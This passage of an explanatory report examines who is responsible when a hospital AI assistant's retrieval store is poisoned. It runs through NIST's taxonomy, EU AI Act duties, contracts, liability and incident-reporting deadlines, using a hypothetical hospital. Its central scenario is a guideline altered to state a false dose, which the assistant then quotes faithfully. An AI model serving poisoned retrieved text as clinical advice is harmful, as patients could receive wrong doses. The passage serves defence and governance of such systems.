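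The American standards agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI, which gives people common names for them but isn't a standard that a product can pass. The 2025 edition treats poisoning as a separate category, but puts poisoned RAG knowledge bases under indirect prompt injection. A hospital that uses the taxonomy as a checklist could therefore buy an injection filter and remain exposed to a guideline that states a false dose without any injected instructions.

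The most practical document for this purpose may be the guidance on AI data security that American agencies published in May 2025 with partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It covers data used to operate AI systems as well as to train them. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking hashes, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. Eastmere could use its manifest, signatures and provenance records to show that it does all three.

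RAND's *Data Provenance* also recommends using vetted documents for RAG and suggests selecting them with trust filters and content scores. The tests of trust ranking described earlier are a reason to prefer a strict list over a score.

Some of this advice may acquire legal weight through prEN 18282, a draft European security standard for the AI Act. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* reports that its contributors supplied 70 pages to the draft. *Development-time threats*, part of the same OWASP resource, treats material retrieved for a prompt as data that needs protection. If the final standard does too, it could settle much of the doubt about how Article 15 applies to retrieval.

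### Who is responsible for an uploaded guideline

Suppose that Eastmere licenses an assistant from a vendor, uploads its own guidelines and also receives national guidance through a feed. The vendor runs the index. This table shows who is best placed to do each task, and the closest legal duty:

| Task | Best placed | Closest legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the national guideline | Issuer | None in the laws described here |
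| Deliver the feed unaltered | Vendor or feed supplier | Device rules, if the product is a device; otherwise mainly the contract |
| Check a local dose before upload | Hospital | Its general duty to provide safe care, and DCB0160 in England |
| Limit who can edit the folder | Hospital | NIS2 in the EU; HIPAA only where patient data is involved |
| Detect changed passages and embeddings | Vendor | Device rules, with no explicit mention of document stores |
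| Remove a withdrawn edition from the index and cache | Vendor, when the hospital asks | None that is specific |

Under the AI Act, a hospital is normally a "deployer". From August 2028, a deployer that controls a high-risk system's input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Guidelines plausibly count as input data, because the system produces its answers from them. This would be the closest the Act comes to requiring hospitals to look after the document store. But a guideline altered to give the wrong dose is still relevant to the system's purpose, so the duty seems poorly suited to preventing poisoning.

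A hospital can also become the provider. Eastmere could become one if it connected its guidelines to a general-purpose chatbot and used it to recommend treatment for individual patients, which the supplier had not intended. The original supplier would then have to provide technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But European Union law exempts suppliers that clearly specify that their system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A hospital should check the contract for this statement before it builds anything, because it could have to meet all of the provider's duties without the supplier's help.

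The amended Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies models, tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs. Documents aren't listed among the supplies covered. A commercial guideline feed might count as a service, but a PDF on an issuer's website probably wouldn't.

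Liability for injuries is also unclear. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer. However, the directive's preamble excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book. A court may have to decide whether a false dose in the assistant's document store is information or a defect in the assistant.

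Eastmere can settle some of these questions by contract. The OWASP guidance states that a customer who uses a hosted model still owns the security of the data it retrieves, and recommends recording responsibilities for each component instead of for the product as a whole. Eastmere would therefore name the organisation responsible for each of the folder, the feed, the index, the graph and the cache. The contract should also give the hospital access to the stored passages and their hashes, so that it can inspect the documents it is responsible for. It should set a deadline for removing a withdrawn document and require the vendor to report any unauthorised change.

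### Reporting an incident

Whether anyone has to report a poisoned guideline depends on the product's legal status and on what happened to patients:

| Situation | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| United States, a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | The hospital, to the manufacturer and, for a death, also to the FDA | 10 working days |
| The same event | The manufacturer, to the FDA | Usually 30 days |
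| EU or Great Britain, serious incident with a device | The manufacturer, to the regulator | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| EU, significant security incident under NIS2 | The hospital, to the national authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report about a month later |
| England, significant harm to a patient | The hospital, to the patient or family | As soon as reasonably practicable |

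If the assistant is not a medical device, the reports in the first three rows may not be required, even for an identical injury. HIPAA's breach notices cover improper access to or disclosure of patient data, so they don't apply when an attacker changes a guideline without accessing or disclosing that data.

Even if the assistant is a medical device, it may be unclear whether poisoning must be reported, because device reports generally start from a malfunction or another problem with the product. A vendor could argue that the assistant worked as designed, since it retrieved the guideline and quoted it accurately. The hospital could reply that a safe product would have detected the change to the guideline. Until a regulator rules on such a case, Eastmere should report suspected poisoning to the vendor and the regulator even when the duty is uncertain, particularly if the false text came through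 a feed. Other hospitals may have the same false dose in their document stores, and the deadlines in the table don't guarantee that anyone will tell them.

The law also sets short minimum periods for keeping logs. From 2028, the AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs they control from high-risk systems for at least six months.
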